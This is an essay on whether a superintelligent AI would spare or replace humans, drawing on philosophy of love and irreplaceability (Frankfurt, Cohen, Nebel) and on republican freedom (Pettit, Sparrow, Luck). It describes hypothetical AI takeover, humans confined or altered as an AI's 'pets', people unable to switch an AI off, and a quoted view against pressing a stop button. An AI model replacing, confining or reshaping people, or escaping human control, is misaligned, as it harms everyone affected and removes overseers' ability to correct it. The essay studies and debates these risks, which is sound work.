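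The argument assumes that the AI wants as much symmetry as it can get. A person who likes symmetry might be satisfied with a pair of matching vases, but an AI that was so easily satisfied would not need people for their symmetry. The small-care argument does not help either, because this AI does not care about people even slightly.

The argument also assumes that the AI could get what it values from something else. This holds if the AI values symmetry, but less obviously if it values a real past, such as humans' history as the species that built the AI.

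### Records, scans and copies

An AI could preserve that past without keeping anyone alive. Besides the digital file of people's atoms, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that preserves people's brains in amber, and one that occasionally runs emulations, or uploads, of humans in a controlled setting. In their story about aliens who buy the record of Earth, digital humans in an "alien zoo" can debate whether it was technically true that everyone died.

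The answer depends on what it takes for a person to survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. *Love and History* (Grau, 2010) recounts how he imagined falling in love with a woman, Mary Smith, who then uses a machine to make an exact replica of herself. Parfit claimed that he would and should love the replica, because she has Mary Smith's psychology and a body exactly like hers. On this view, an accurate emulation might give people most of what they want from survival.

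A stored file is much worse, since nobody has any experiences until someone runs it. An AI that wanted information about people might seldom need to run the file, and could stop once it had its answer. It would also have a reason to prefer emulations to bodies, because bodies would take far more resources to keep, by Greenblatt's estimates.

### Refusing a better substitute

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that values a quality and looks for the most efficient source of it. People often value a particular person and would not accept a substitute with more of some quality. A father does not want to exchange his daughter for a cleverer girl, or even for two, and would find the offer insulting. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Grau quotes, observed that an adult may fall in love with someone because of her characteristics, but that the love does not transfer to another person who has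 the same characteristics or "scores" higher.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, goes further, saying that love need not be a response to any merit in the beloved. Parents usually see their children as valuable because they love them, and some love children in whom they can see no particular merit. In a line Grau quotes from the same lectures, Frankfurt adds that "there can be no equivalent substitute" for the beloved. If an AI loved people in this way, it would not matter that it could make something more symmetrical or more amusing.

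Frankfurt also thinks that some choices are unthinkable for a rational person. She has the power and skill to make them but cannot bring herself to, and needing to weigh their advantages would show that something was wrong with her. An AI that found killing people unthinkable would never compare them with possible replacements.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that "one's reason for loving a person is one's relationship to her" (quoted in *On “Love as Valuing a Relationship”*, 2007). A stranger may have all the good qualities of a friend of 20 years, but not the shared history.

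A thought experiment in Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* separates the person from her qualities. In it, your close friend is leaving for a distant planet exactly like Earth, where she will live just as she would have here. You will never be in touch with her again, but an exact duplicate, created a moment before, will take over her job and her place in your life. Grau says most people would find this disturbing, even though the duplicate has all her qualities. If you were the one leaving and your friend did not mind the exchange, you might wonder whether she had ever loved you.

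Pet owners do not always value a pet as an individual. Grau discusses Missy, a dog whose rich owners funded a $2.3 million project to clone her. They accepted that the clone would not be Missy, but seemed to think it would be the next best thing. Critics called them too sentimental, but Grau thinks they may not have been sentimental enough, because they seemed attached to Missy's coat and playfulness rather than to Missy herself. So an AI that loved people as some owners love their pets might be content with copies.

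### Cohen's defence of existing value

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, whether a person or a thing, even when something more valuable could replace it. Suppose a sculptor can make a slightly better statue only by destroying a fine one. In a passage quoted in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021), Cohen writes that someone who happily agrees to this treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". The symmetry-loving AI treats people in the same way, as vessels of symmetry.

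Some people doubt that this bias exists or is reasonable. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, considers the reply that an old building or painting may be worth more than its replacement because its history adds to its value. Someone who always chose the more valuable thing would then keep the original without any bias. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* attributes the attitude to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

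Nebel points out that someone can value a thing for its own sake and still accept losing it. He imagines a person who values a dress because it was Princess Diana's, and who loses it while acquiring another of hers. It is not obvious that this person has much to regret. Grau makes a similar point about the guitars that Jimi Hendrix played. One collector may want only the guitar from Woodstock, while another would accept any of them. A modern duplicate would satisfy neither, so refusing duplicates does not show which kind of collector someone is. An AI that valued humans as the species that built it might, like the second collector, be satisfied with any few thousand of them.

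Cohen was also making a claim about what is rational and right, not predicting how every intelligent mind would behave. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the bias on human psychology. People become attached to things that form part of their lives, even ordinary ones, and find it painful to lose them. Cohen himself wrote, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Against Renaming Victoria* (2018), that people are attached to particular things "because we need to belong to something". An AI might not have that need, so it could fully understand Cohen's essay and still replace the statue.

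### Experiments on originals and copies

Research on why people prefer originals gives some support to the art-lover analogy. *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold as a Vermeer in 1937 but lost its high value as soon as it was found to be by the forger Han van Meegeren, although the painting itself had not changed. The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom reported five experiments on such preferences in *Art and authenticity* (2011).

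*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment in which 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same scene. Half of them read that two artists had painted the scene independently, and they tended to give the paintings similar values. The others read that the second artist had seen the first painting and decided to copy it. They valued the first painting especially highly and the copy especially little. Both groups saw the same pictures, so the difference came from what people believed about how the artists had made them.

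In the other experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. Some read that he worked mostly with his hands, others that he relied on machinery. People thought the sculpture was worth much more if it was made by hand, but the method made far less difference for the furniture. Newman (2013), in *The duality of art*, reports that people also valued a reproduction by the artist himself well above an authorised one by his assistant. He links these results to a belief in contagion, the idea that an object takes on some special essence from a person who touches it. People who would refuse to wear a sweater that Hitler had touched seem to hold a version of this belief.

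In a later study, Newman and two colleagues compared artworks with humans and tools. According to the Yale Daily News, they found that people see artworks as somewhere between the two. People tend to believe that an artwork, like a human, cannot be recreated without losing something.

These experiments show that people can value an exact copy less than the original, which is a problem for any argument that assumes valuing a quality means seeking its easiest source. But participants judged the value of objects in imagined situations, and the experiments did not test whether anyone would refuse an exchange. A museum that would never accept a copy of its Vermeer might still sell the Vermeer to buy a Rembrandt. An AI with the same taste might reject clones of living people but accept new humans in their place, since they would also be originals.

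The result for furniture is also a reason for concern, because it shows that people prefer originals much less for some kinds of object than for others, and an AI might think about people the way people think about chairs. If the preference for originals depends partly on a belief that touch transfers an essence, a superintelligence that did not hold that belief might not share the preference, unless it picked up the preference alone from human writing.

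### How attachment changes the choice

Suppose that an AI values good conversation and, to use invented figures, gets 10 points of it a year from a living woman. With the resources she uses, it could run ten artificial conversationalists, each slightly duller at 9 points a year, for a total of 90. If the AI values only conversation, it will replace her. It would keep her only if its attachment to her in particular were worth more than the 80-point difference.

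Now suppose that the AI also values this particular woman, by an extra amount Δ. Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other*, writes the condition for replacing x with y as

y − x > Δ(x)

Here the left-hand side is 90 − 10 = 80, so the AI will keep her only if its attachment to her is worth at least 80 points. In the table's third option, the AI scans her brain, lets her body die, and runs the scan as one of the ten. The scan's conversation is worth 9 points, like each of the others'.

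| What the AI values | Keeps her alive | Replaces her with ten others | Runs a scan of her and nine others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Conversation, and her by 20 points | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Conversation, and her by 100 points | 110 | 90 | 90 |
| Conversation, and her by 100 points, whether in her body or as a scan | 110 | 90 | 190 |

In the second row, the AI values her for her own sake twice as much as it values her conversation, but still replaces her. Cohen's bias can also be outweighed. He objected to destroying a statue to replace it with one that was only somewhat better, but a superintelligence could probably find something it considered much better than a human. She would be safer with an AI that loved her in Frankfurt's sense, because it would not consider any number of conversationalists equivalent to her.

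The last row shows that even a strong attachment might not keep her body alive. An AI that agreed with Parfit would think it had lost nothing important by scanning her, and the scan would free enough resources for nine more conversationalists. She and the AI might disagree about whether she would survive the scan.

Bader raises a further difficulty for Cohen. Once the substitutes existed, they too would be particular things with a claim to loyalty. If the AI counted in advance an attachment of 100 points to each of the ten, replacing her would be worth 1,090 points, and its loyalty would no longer protect her. Nebel reports the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's answer that valuing something in this way involves attachment, which requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with a thing that does not exist yet. But this favours people only while the AI has nothing else to be attached to.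 If it had already built the conversationalists for some other purpose, it might be as loyal to them as to her.

### Whether an AI would value individuals or a type

In *Love and History*, Grau describes a test from the philosopher Robert Kraut that could also apply to an AI. The test for whether someone loves a particular person or only her qualities is whether they would have the same attitude toward another person with those qualities. Researchers could ask AI models to make related choices, such as whether to save a patient or let her die and create a happier person. Models do not always act on their answers, so researchers would also have to observe them in tasks where people seem replaceable.

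The text a model first learns from contains a great deal about love for individuals. In novels, letters and obituaries, people grieve for a particular person, and a friend who suggested a replacement would seem heartless. A model that learned to play a loving character from such writing would probably learn to refuse substitutes as part of the role.

The same text includes respectable arguments for replacing people. Nebel notes that classical utilitarians believe morality can require ending a worthwhile life to create a new one. They would not do this lightly in practice, since killing frightens and bereaves other people. But a superintelligence that accepted the theory might be able to replace everyone at once, leaving nobody frightened or bereaved. It would be acting out of concern for well-being, but nobody now alive would benefit.

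Later training gives a model less reason to become attached to anyone. A chatbot talks to millions of people, and developers want it to treat them all with the same consideration. Kolodny and Grau argue that love depends on a relationship or a shared history, and a model has little of either with most of its users, although some chatbots now remember past conversations. Reinforcement learning may discourage attachment even more, because any two results with the same score are interchangeable. An AI that learned to want satisfied users might be just as pleased with artificial users who were easier to satisfy.

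An AI could, however, care about individuals without being attached to them. An emergency doctor may never have met her patient and may not like him much, but she would not let him die so that someone could create a healthier man. Nebel's explanation fits this case. He thinks people have reason to preserve some things because preservation is good for those things. Dying is usually bad for a living person, while a substitute who is never created loses nothing. This kind of concern doesn't require a shared history and could extend to eight billion strangers, so it is a more promising basis for human survival than an owner's love for her dog.

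Anthropic wants Claude to care both about the people it deals with and about humanity as a whole. In nearly every chat, the two kinds of care lead to the same behaviour, because helping the user is also good for humanity. They would lead to different behaviour if an AI could replace those people with others who were better off. Ordinary training may not include such cases, and a developer who never trained or tested a model on them would not know which kind of care the model had learned.

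### What attachment to individuals would still allow

An AI that would not accept a replacement for any person might still keep people locked up. A collector installs alarms because her paintings are irreplaceable, and many owners keep a beloved cat indoors because of the traffic. The more an AI minded losing a particular person, the more reason it would have to stop him from climbing mountains. If it loved him in Frankfurt's sense, which means aiming at his good, it would not confine him in misery, but it could still confine him in comfort if it thought that was good for him.

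Attachment would not protect people from being altered either. Nozick observed that love lasts when the beloved's characteristics change, which is part of what makes it loyal. An AI that loved a woman could therefore make her calmer, more obedient or less fond of solitude, and she would still be the woman it loved. Similarly, the owners of *The Night Watch* cut strips off it, but they would have objected if someone had swapped it for another painting.

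Cohen also thought that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit themselves, and he called an attitude of "universal mastery" repugnant. An AI that agreed would leave people's characters alone, much as some conservationists leave wild animals alone. Quigley defends Cohen's idea by arguing that people who are always striving to improve things may be less happy than those who are content with what they have. This is a good reason for a human to accept some things as given, but it would apply to an AI only if the AI needed contentment.

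An AI attached only to individual people would protect future children least, because it could not be attached to a child who does not exist. It might prefer that there were no births, since each would give it one more irreplaceable person to look after. It could keep everyone now alive for thousands of years and be content for the species to end with them. An AI that valued humanity as a type would want more births, but could let the people now alive die once it had enough others. To protect both present and future people, an AI would have to care about each living person and also want humanity to continue.

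## Whether life under a kind AI would be good for people

An AI that loved each person as an individual might still keep everyone indoors. But suppose it keeps people healthy, gives them nearly everything they ask for, and hardly ever stops them from doing what they want.

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck explains why it matters now whether this outcome would be good. Most people board planes despite the small risk of a crash, because the flight will probably get them where they want to go. But if the best they could hope for was a hijacking in which everyone got off safely after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home whatever the odds. Likewise, if the best people can expect from building a superintelligence is life as its pet, and that life is bad, they should not build it unless the alternatives are even worse.

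### Freedom and the kind master

Sparrow thinks life as a pet is bad because pets are not free. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived a "republican" tradition in political thought, unrelated to the American party. Pettit thinks freedom requires more than what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the common idea that people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. In Pettit's view, a slave with a kind, lazy master is not free, even if he goes for years without receiving an order.

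In his 2014 book *Just Freedom*, Pettit uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, dotes on her and calls her his skylark and his squirrel. She can do most of what she likes, but only because he lets her.

Pettit says that Torvald dominates Nora. In the 1997 definition that Sparrow quotes, one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

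1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. It can do so in some of the choices that the other party is in a position to make.

Because the definition concerns a capacity, Torvald dominates Nora even if he never interferes. His power is arbitrary if he can use it as he pleases and nothing forces him to respect her interests as she sees them. In an earlier version of the definition, quoted in *Digital Domination* (2025), the powerful party can interfere "with impunity and at will". Domination also comes in degrees, since one master may have power over more choices than another, or find it easier to use.

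Governments interfere with everyone through measures such as taxes and speed limits. Pettit thinks they can do this without dominating anyone if citizens can effectively contest their decisions. People from every part of society must be able to challenge the interests and ideas behind a policy. He calls the power that protects people from domination "antipower".

Pettit, in a remark quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), distinguishes people who happen to escape interference "because the powers that be quite like you" from people who are more or less invulnerable to it. If the argument from affection is right, people under a kind AI would have only the first kind of safety, as pets do.

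Pettit also suggests an "eyeball test": free citizens can look one another in the eye without grovelling, even if some are much richer than others. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence. He argues that they would have good reason to pander to it, as cats and dogs please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it would react. He adds that many women and many employees already know what it is like to live at the mercy of someone else's moods.

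The test works only if people have an accurate sense of who has power over them. A spaniel will happily look its owner in the eye. People who grew up with a gentle AI might feel just as relaxed, so their ease would not prove that they were free.

### Why a guarantee of kindness would not be enough

A friendly AI might interfere only when it was good for people. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He takes more seriously an idea he draws from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the AI acts like a civil service rather than a parliament, finding out what people want and doing it.

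Sparrow objects that people are free only if power is "hostage to reason". A government has to listen to its citizens, and they have to be able to stop it if its reasons do not convince them, by overthrowing it as a last resort. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so even if it consulted them regularly, it would do so only by choice.

Even if an AI's builders could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, Sparrow thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. In his view, people would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He wonders whether a machine with such limits on its desires would count as an agent, and doubts that people could impose them. Fixing the AI's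 goals would also make it more dangerous if its idea of human interests differed from people's own.

An AI that will certainly never want to harm people differs little from one that cannot want to, and it is hard to see why so much freedom should depend on that difference. Sparrow is more convincing when he says that nobody knows how to guarantee either.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a superintelligence with much less authority. Its constitution gives it a narrow task, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions must regularly renew its mandate and can dissolve it. Central banks work roughly this way, since unelected experts run them under a mandate that legislators can, and occasionally do, change.

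When an institution dominates people, the usual republican remedy is to reform it with stronger oversight, a tighter mandate or new officials. Rost argues that this remedy "loses its target" if the domination comes from the gap in ability between people and the AI. People might have a legal right to switch the AI off but no practical way to do so. He suggests that several superintelligences with different goals could check one another. That might help, but people would then depend on the AIs' rivalry as well as their kindness.

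Rost also points out that Pettit developed his theory for rulers and citizens of roughly similar ability. The theory may need new work before anyone can say what control over a superintelligence would mean. This is a difficulty for Sparrow, who applies it to superintelligence.

Another difficulty is that people who could switch off an AI at will would have arbitrary power over it. *The Veto Variable* notes that if domination could wrong the AI, the same theory would condemn this arrangement. Sparrow likewise sees a "profound tension" between an AI's freedom and people's. The simplest way to avoid the problem is not to create the AI.

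He thinks people have strong reason to stop AI research if it might lead to a superintelligence. He allows that in some circumstances they should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, but wants them to see that prospect as a "threat rather than promise". He suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook its power partly because powerful technology investors fund them, and gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute as examples. That suspicion is less plausible now that both organisations want to stop the development of superintelligence.

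### Luck's comparison with God

Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in four steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Anyone who wants to be free should want to have no dominator.
3. Anyone who wants to have no dominator should hope that nobody ever builds a friendly superintelligence.
4. So people should hope that nobody ever builds one.

The third step depends on the claim that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. Luck then applies the same argument to God. If the argument is sound, it seems that people should not want God to exist either. Luck addresses this to anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe in God.

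He chose the comparison partly because philosophers have spent well over a thousand years thinking about a being far more powerful than humans. Pettit himself once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the republic he described.

Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God, who is all-powerful, knows everything and is free from irrational influences. Such a God would know the best thing to do and would do it. Luck avoids the God of any particular religion because the God who played a part in the deaths of Job's children, for example, clearly could interfere arbitrarily. The comparison only requires God to be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI. It works even if God never intervenes in the world, as long as God could.

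Luck looks for a difference that would count against the AI but not against God. He goes through Sparrow's reasons and finds that they all seem to apply to both:

| Sparrow on a friendly AI | Luck on God |
|---|---|
| It would dominate people even if it interfered only for their good | God would mean well and know best, but people would have no control over what God did |
| It might consult people, but they could not overthrow it | Nobody could remove God from power |
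| If it could not want to harm people, it might not be an agent | God cannot want anything immoral or irrational, but people still regard God as an agent |
| People could not meet it as equals | God is further above people than any AI would be |

Luck adds that a person who is incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun is no less of an agent for it. If he is right, an AI that could not want to harm people might be an agent too, which would weaken one of Sparrow's doubts.

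Having found no relevant difference, Luck questions the first premise, that people should want to be free. He imagines a future in which a friendly superintelligence helps people invent technologies that transform them. The people become decadent and fearful, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their life of luxury. Humanity then destroys or dominates all other sentient life, unless the AI can act against human interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks the future in which the AI intervenes is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity.

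He concludes that people should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so. Such a dominator would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but it would let a parent scold a child a little too harshly, because preventing that wrong would not be worth the loss of freedom.

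Luck also uses parenting to argue that some domination is permissible, without claiming that adults are like children. Luck quotes the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents could not lose the power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's lives without sacrificing more important things, including adequate care and intimacy. Gheaus still wants parents to dominate their children as little as they can.

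He makes the same point about a civilisation of very wise and kind aliens that could overpower humanity but would do so only if doing so was right. It seems self-centred to him to wish that no such aliens existed. He does not claim that a friendly superintelligence would be good, and he is not particularly confident that it would be the right kind of dominator.

### Which premise carries the dispute

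Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) replied in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they do not. Sparrow does not seem to have published a reply to Luck.

Sparrow could accept the comparison with God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God. In 2011 Guy Kahane argued that this hope can be reasonable, because God's existence might deprive people of privacy and independence. Sparrow could also reply that people have to decide whether to build a ruling AI but not whether to create God, a difference Luck does not discuss. Someone could welcome a perfectly good ruler who already existed and still refuse to build one whose goodness nobody could check.

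Luck says the first premise may be false, though he wants people to be free. The problem is the step from the first premise to the second. If freedom is one good thing among several, people can want it and still accept some domination in return for something better, such as a cure for cancer or an end to war. In that case, Sparrow's argument shows that a friendly superintelligence would have a serious drawback. To show that nobody should want one, he must also argue that freedom outweighs everything the superintelligence could offer. He partly concedes this when he says that the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed", which they might be.

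Luck's story about the aliens shows that someone should be able to stop humanity from committing an atrocity. A republican could accept that, since humanity was about to dominate everyone else. But Luck also needs to show that the same agent should have power over everything people do, and the story does not support that. A police officer can stop a murder without being able to dissolve the murderer's marriage. Luck could answer that any AI able to stop a technologically advanced humanity would also be able to control everything else people do. That is probably true, but it is also why Sparrow wants to stop the research.

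Even a dominator that always knew best might have no right to rule. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing best gives someone the right to rule. For example, a doctor may know exactly what you should eat, but she has no right to stop you from eating anything else.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to Luck. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning if they can judge its record. But Rost objects that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. Luck's distinction between right and wrong domination is reasonable, but people living under a superintelligence might have no way to tell which kind it was.

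### The appeal of being looked after

Some people would happily accept life under a kind AI without a philosophical defence of it. Wozniak thought people would want to be the family pet. Most people already give up control when it suits them, such as when they board a plane or have an operation. However, passengers choose to fly, inspectors check the airline, and the flight ends after a few hours.

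In online discussions of AI, some people doubt that human nature includes a firm objection to becoming a pet. They argue that humans could not have evolved a specific dislike of being kept by an AI, because it never happened to their ancestors. The closest thing their ancestors experienced was living under a much more powerful human. Someone in Genghis Khan's position could leave many descendants, but rebelling against him greatly reduced a person's chances of leaving any, so people may have evolved to be content as followers when they could not lead.

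Childhood supports the same conclusion, since nearly everyone starts life in the care of powerful adults and comes away with both good and bad feelings about it. If people had to choose between dying and living as well-kept pets, they would probably talk themselves out of the bad feelings. Many people today could not survive by their own efforts, and their lives are still worth living.

This is a good argument against the claim that life as a pet would be worthless. A happy pet is better off than a dead one, and Sparrow's objection to such a life is a poor reason to prefer extinction. But the argument depends on those being the only choices, and on feelings that would adjust to whatever happened. Sledge, the inventor in "With Folded Hands", for example, said he was happy after the surgery.

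*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes how people might drift into dependence without any takeover. An AI offers to spare them the effort of deciding, and they gradually let it choose their dinner, their job, whom to date and how to vote, becoming "happy slaves". A vote means little if the voter has no view of their own, and the loss of such views would weaken the public argument that Pettit thinks keeps governments in check. Rost describes a similar drift among legislatures, which might keep handing subjects to an AI because it handled the previous ones so well. Even if every step were democratic, people would end up with little left to decide.

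A reader of a newsletter by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, replied that most people have no real political power now but can still run their own lives, and that they might have more control under a benevolent Emperor Claudius than they have today. This is plausible, because few people would notice losing their say in national policy, but most would notice if they no longer had to work for a bad boss.

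The history of Claudius is less reassuring, since he became emperor because guards had murdered his predecessor, Caligula, and Nero succeeded him. Romans could remove a terrible emperor, at some risk to themselves, but people could not remove a superintelligence that changed for the worse. However, an AI need not die and leave its power to an heir, so a good one might last much longer than a good emperor.

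Wozniak seems to have become more cautious. He signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. It is hard to sign this and still look forward to the future he described in 2015, because a family pet does not control the family.

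### Whether keeping pets can be just

Philosophers who study animals have a similar argument about dogs and cats. The legal scholar Gary Francione and his colleague Anna Charlton live with rescued dogs and love them, but in a 2016 essay, *The case against pets*, they argued that a just world would have no pets. The law treats a dog as property, so its owner can largely decide how much its interests count. In their view, kinder owners would not solve the problem, because pets depend on people for food, exercise and company and, unlike children, remain dependent all their lives.

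Francione would care for the animals already alive but stop breeding them. He has said he would end pet-keeping even if only two dogs were left and he could guarantee all their puppies a loving home.

In their 2011 book *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argued for reforming the relationship instead. They do not think dependence is degrading, since everyone depends on others in childhood and illness, and usually in old age. They draw on the disability movement, which has shown that people with severe intellectual disabilities can take part in society if others learn to understand what they want. A dog can also make its preferences clear to someone who knows it well. Donaldson and Kymlicka would make domesticated animals citizens, with a right to live in the community and to have their interests count in making its rules. They would treat wild animals more like sovereign nations,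 whose territory outsiders should not take over or govern.

An AI could treat humans as citizens of a shared society, or leave Earth to them as a sovereign country. Humans are much better suited to either status than dogs or deer, because they can say what they want and negotiate. Either would be far better than life as property, and many people would probably consider it a good life.

But animals cannot enforce the rights that Donaldson and Kymlicka would give them. Humans would write the laws and run the courts, so a dog with citizenship would still not be free of domination by Pettit's test. If the reformed relationship is just anyway, then justice between very unequal parties cannot require the weaker one to be free of domination. That conclusion would support Luck's view. Sparrow's reasoning leads closer to the view of Francione, who thinks such relationships should not begin.

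Francione's remedy, however, is to let the pets die out, which most dog owners find hard to accept. People who agree with Sparrow would prevent the relationship from starting by not creating the AI that would be humanity's owner.

### The loss of humanity's wider future

Even if people were content and the AI treated them justly, they might still have lost a great deal, because the AI would decide what happened to everything beyond their home. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be "a waste of a universe" for humanity to end up in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars with life, though they think even the terrarium is unlikely.

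The small-care argument makes this loss easy to calculate. Suppose again that an AI could reach a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, and that it left people the Sun. Their share would be

1 / (10⁹ × 10¹¹) = 10⁻²⁰

An AI might spare people because they need so little, but it would then give them only that little, which is almost nothing compared with what they might have had.

Whether it matters that humanity would be confined to one star depends partly on the value of creating more people. On one view, creating a happy person makes the world better, so confinement would prevent an astronomical number of good lives. Others think that nobody loses anything by never being born. They could still regret that their grandchildren would have no chance to leave, as someone might regret that an island they like has no boats.

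Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes anything that would permanently and drastically limit the potential of intelligent life from Earth. By that standard, keeping people in a comfortable zoo could count as a catastrophe. But an AI that people built would also be intelligent life from Earth. If it filled the galaxies with conscious machines that enjoyed their lives, a defender of that future could say that no potential had been lost. Musk leans toward this view. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the outcome is good as long as intelligence, ideally including human intelligence, continues into the future. Mowshowitz comments that Musk is pro-human in theory but is helping to bring about a non-human future.

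How permanent the loss is also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates people's present influence, H, from the probability, Q, that they will keep meaningful influence or regain it. H runs from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong influence. The chance of permanent loss is then

P(permanent loss) = 1 − Q

A country under foreign occupation may have an H close to 0 and still have a good chance of winning back its government. A superintelligence, by contrast, might usually do as people asked, which would give them a fairly high H for the moment, but they would have no way to make it start again if it stopped.

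The paper does not require people to supervise every decision. Humans delegate all the time and remain in charge as long as they can change the goals and the rules. They could therefore let AI run power stations and hospitals without giving up control of their future, provided they could still take those jobs back.

### The choice not to build it

Musk does not expect people to keep that ability, because, he told Patel, there might one day be a million times more intelligence in silicon than in living things. Patel agreed that it was implausible for humans to keep 99% of the control, and said that trying to would be "asking for a coup". He preferred a civilisation in which many kinds of intelligence could get along.

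Musk went further in a July interview with The Economist, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He thought it unlikely that people would still be in control in ten years, and he expected "amazing abundance", with anyone able to have anything they could think of. When reminded that he had once put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, he said there was still some risk. But he had decided to be optimistic, and said that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it". The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* said that this optimism "conveniently serves his own interests".

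Even given his concession, an inability to control a superintelligence would only be a reason to hope it has good values if someone were going to build one anyway. Rob Bensinger proposes an international ban instead. In the reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Bensinger grants that a ban won't happen by default, but he says people can make it more likely by calling their elected representatives or writing articles, and he thinks they have no better options.

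Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one version of such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances in AI but let people keep using current, safe systems, and it would last until development could continue without risks such as human extinction. Sparrow's objection would call for a longer ban, since he would object even to a perfectly safe superintelligence.

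If superintelligence were banned, people might die of diseases it could have cured. Governments would also need the power to inspect data centres and punish anyone who broke the rules, and some would abuse it. But voters, courts and rival governments can contest that kind of power, at least in countries where citizens are reasonably free, and a later generation could lift the ban if it thought the decision was wrong.
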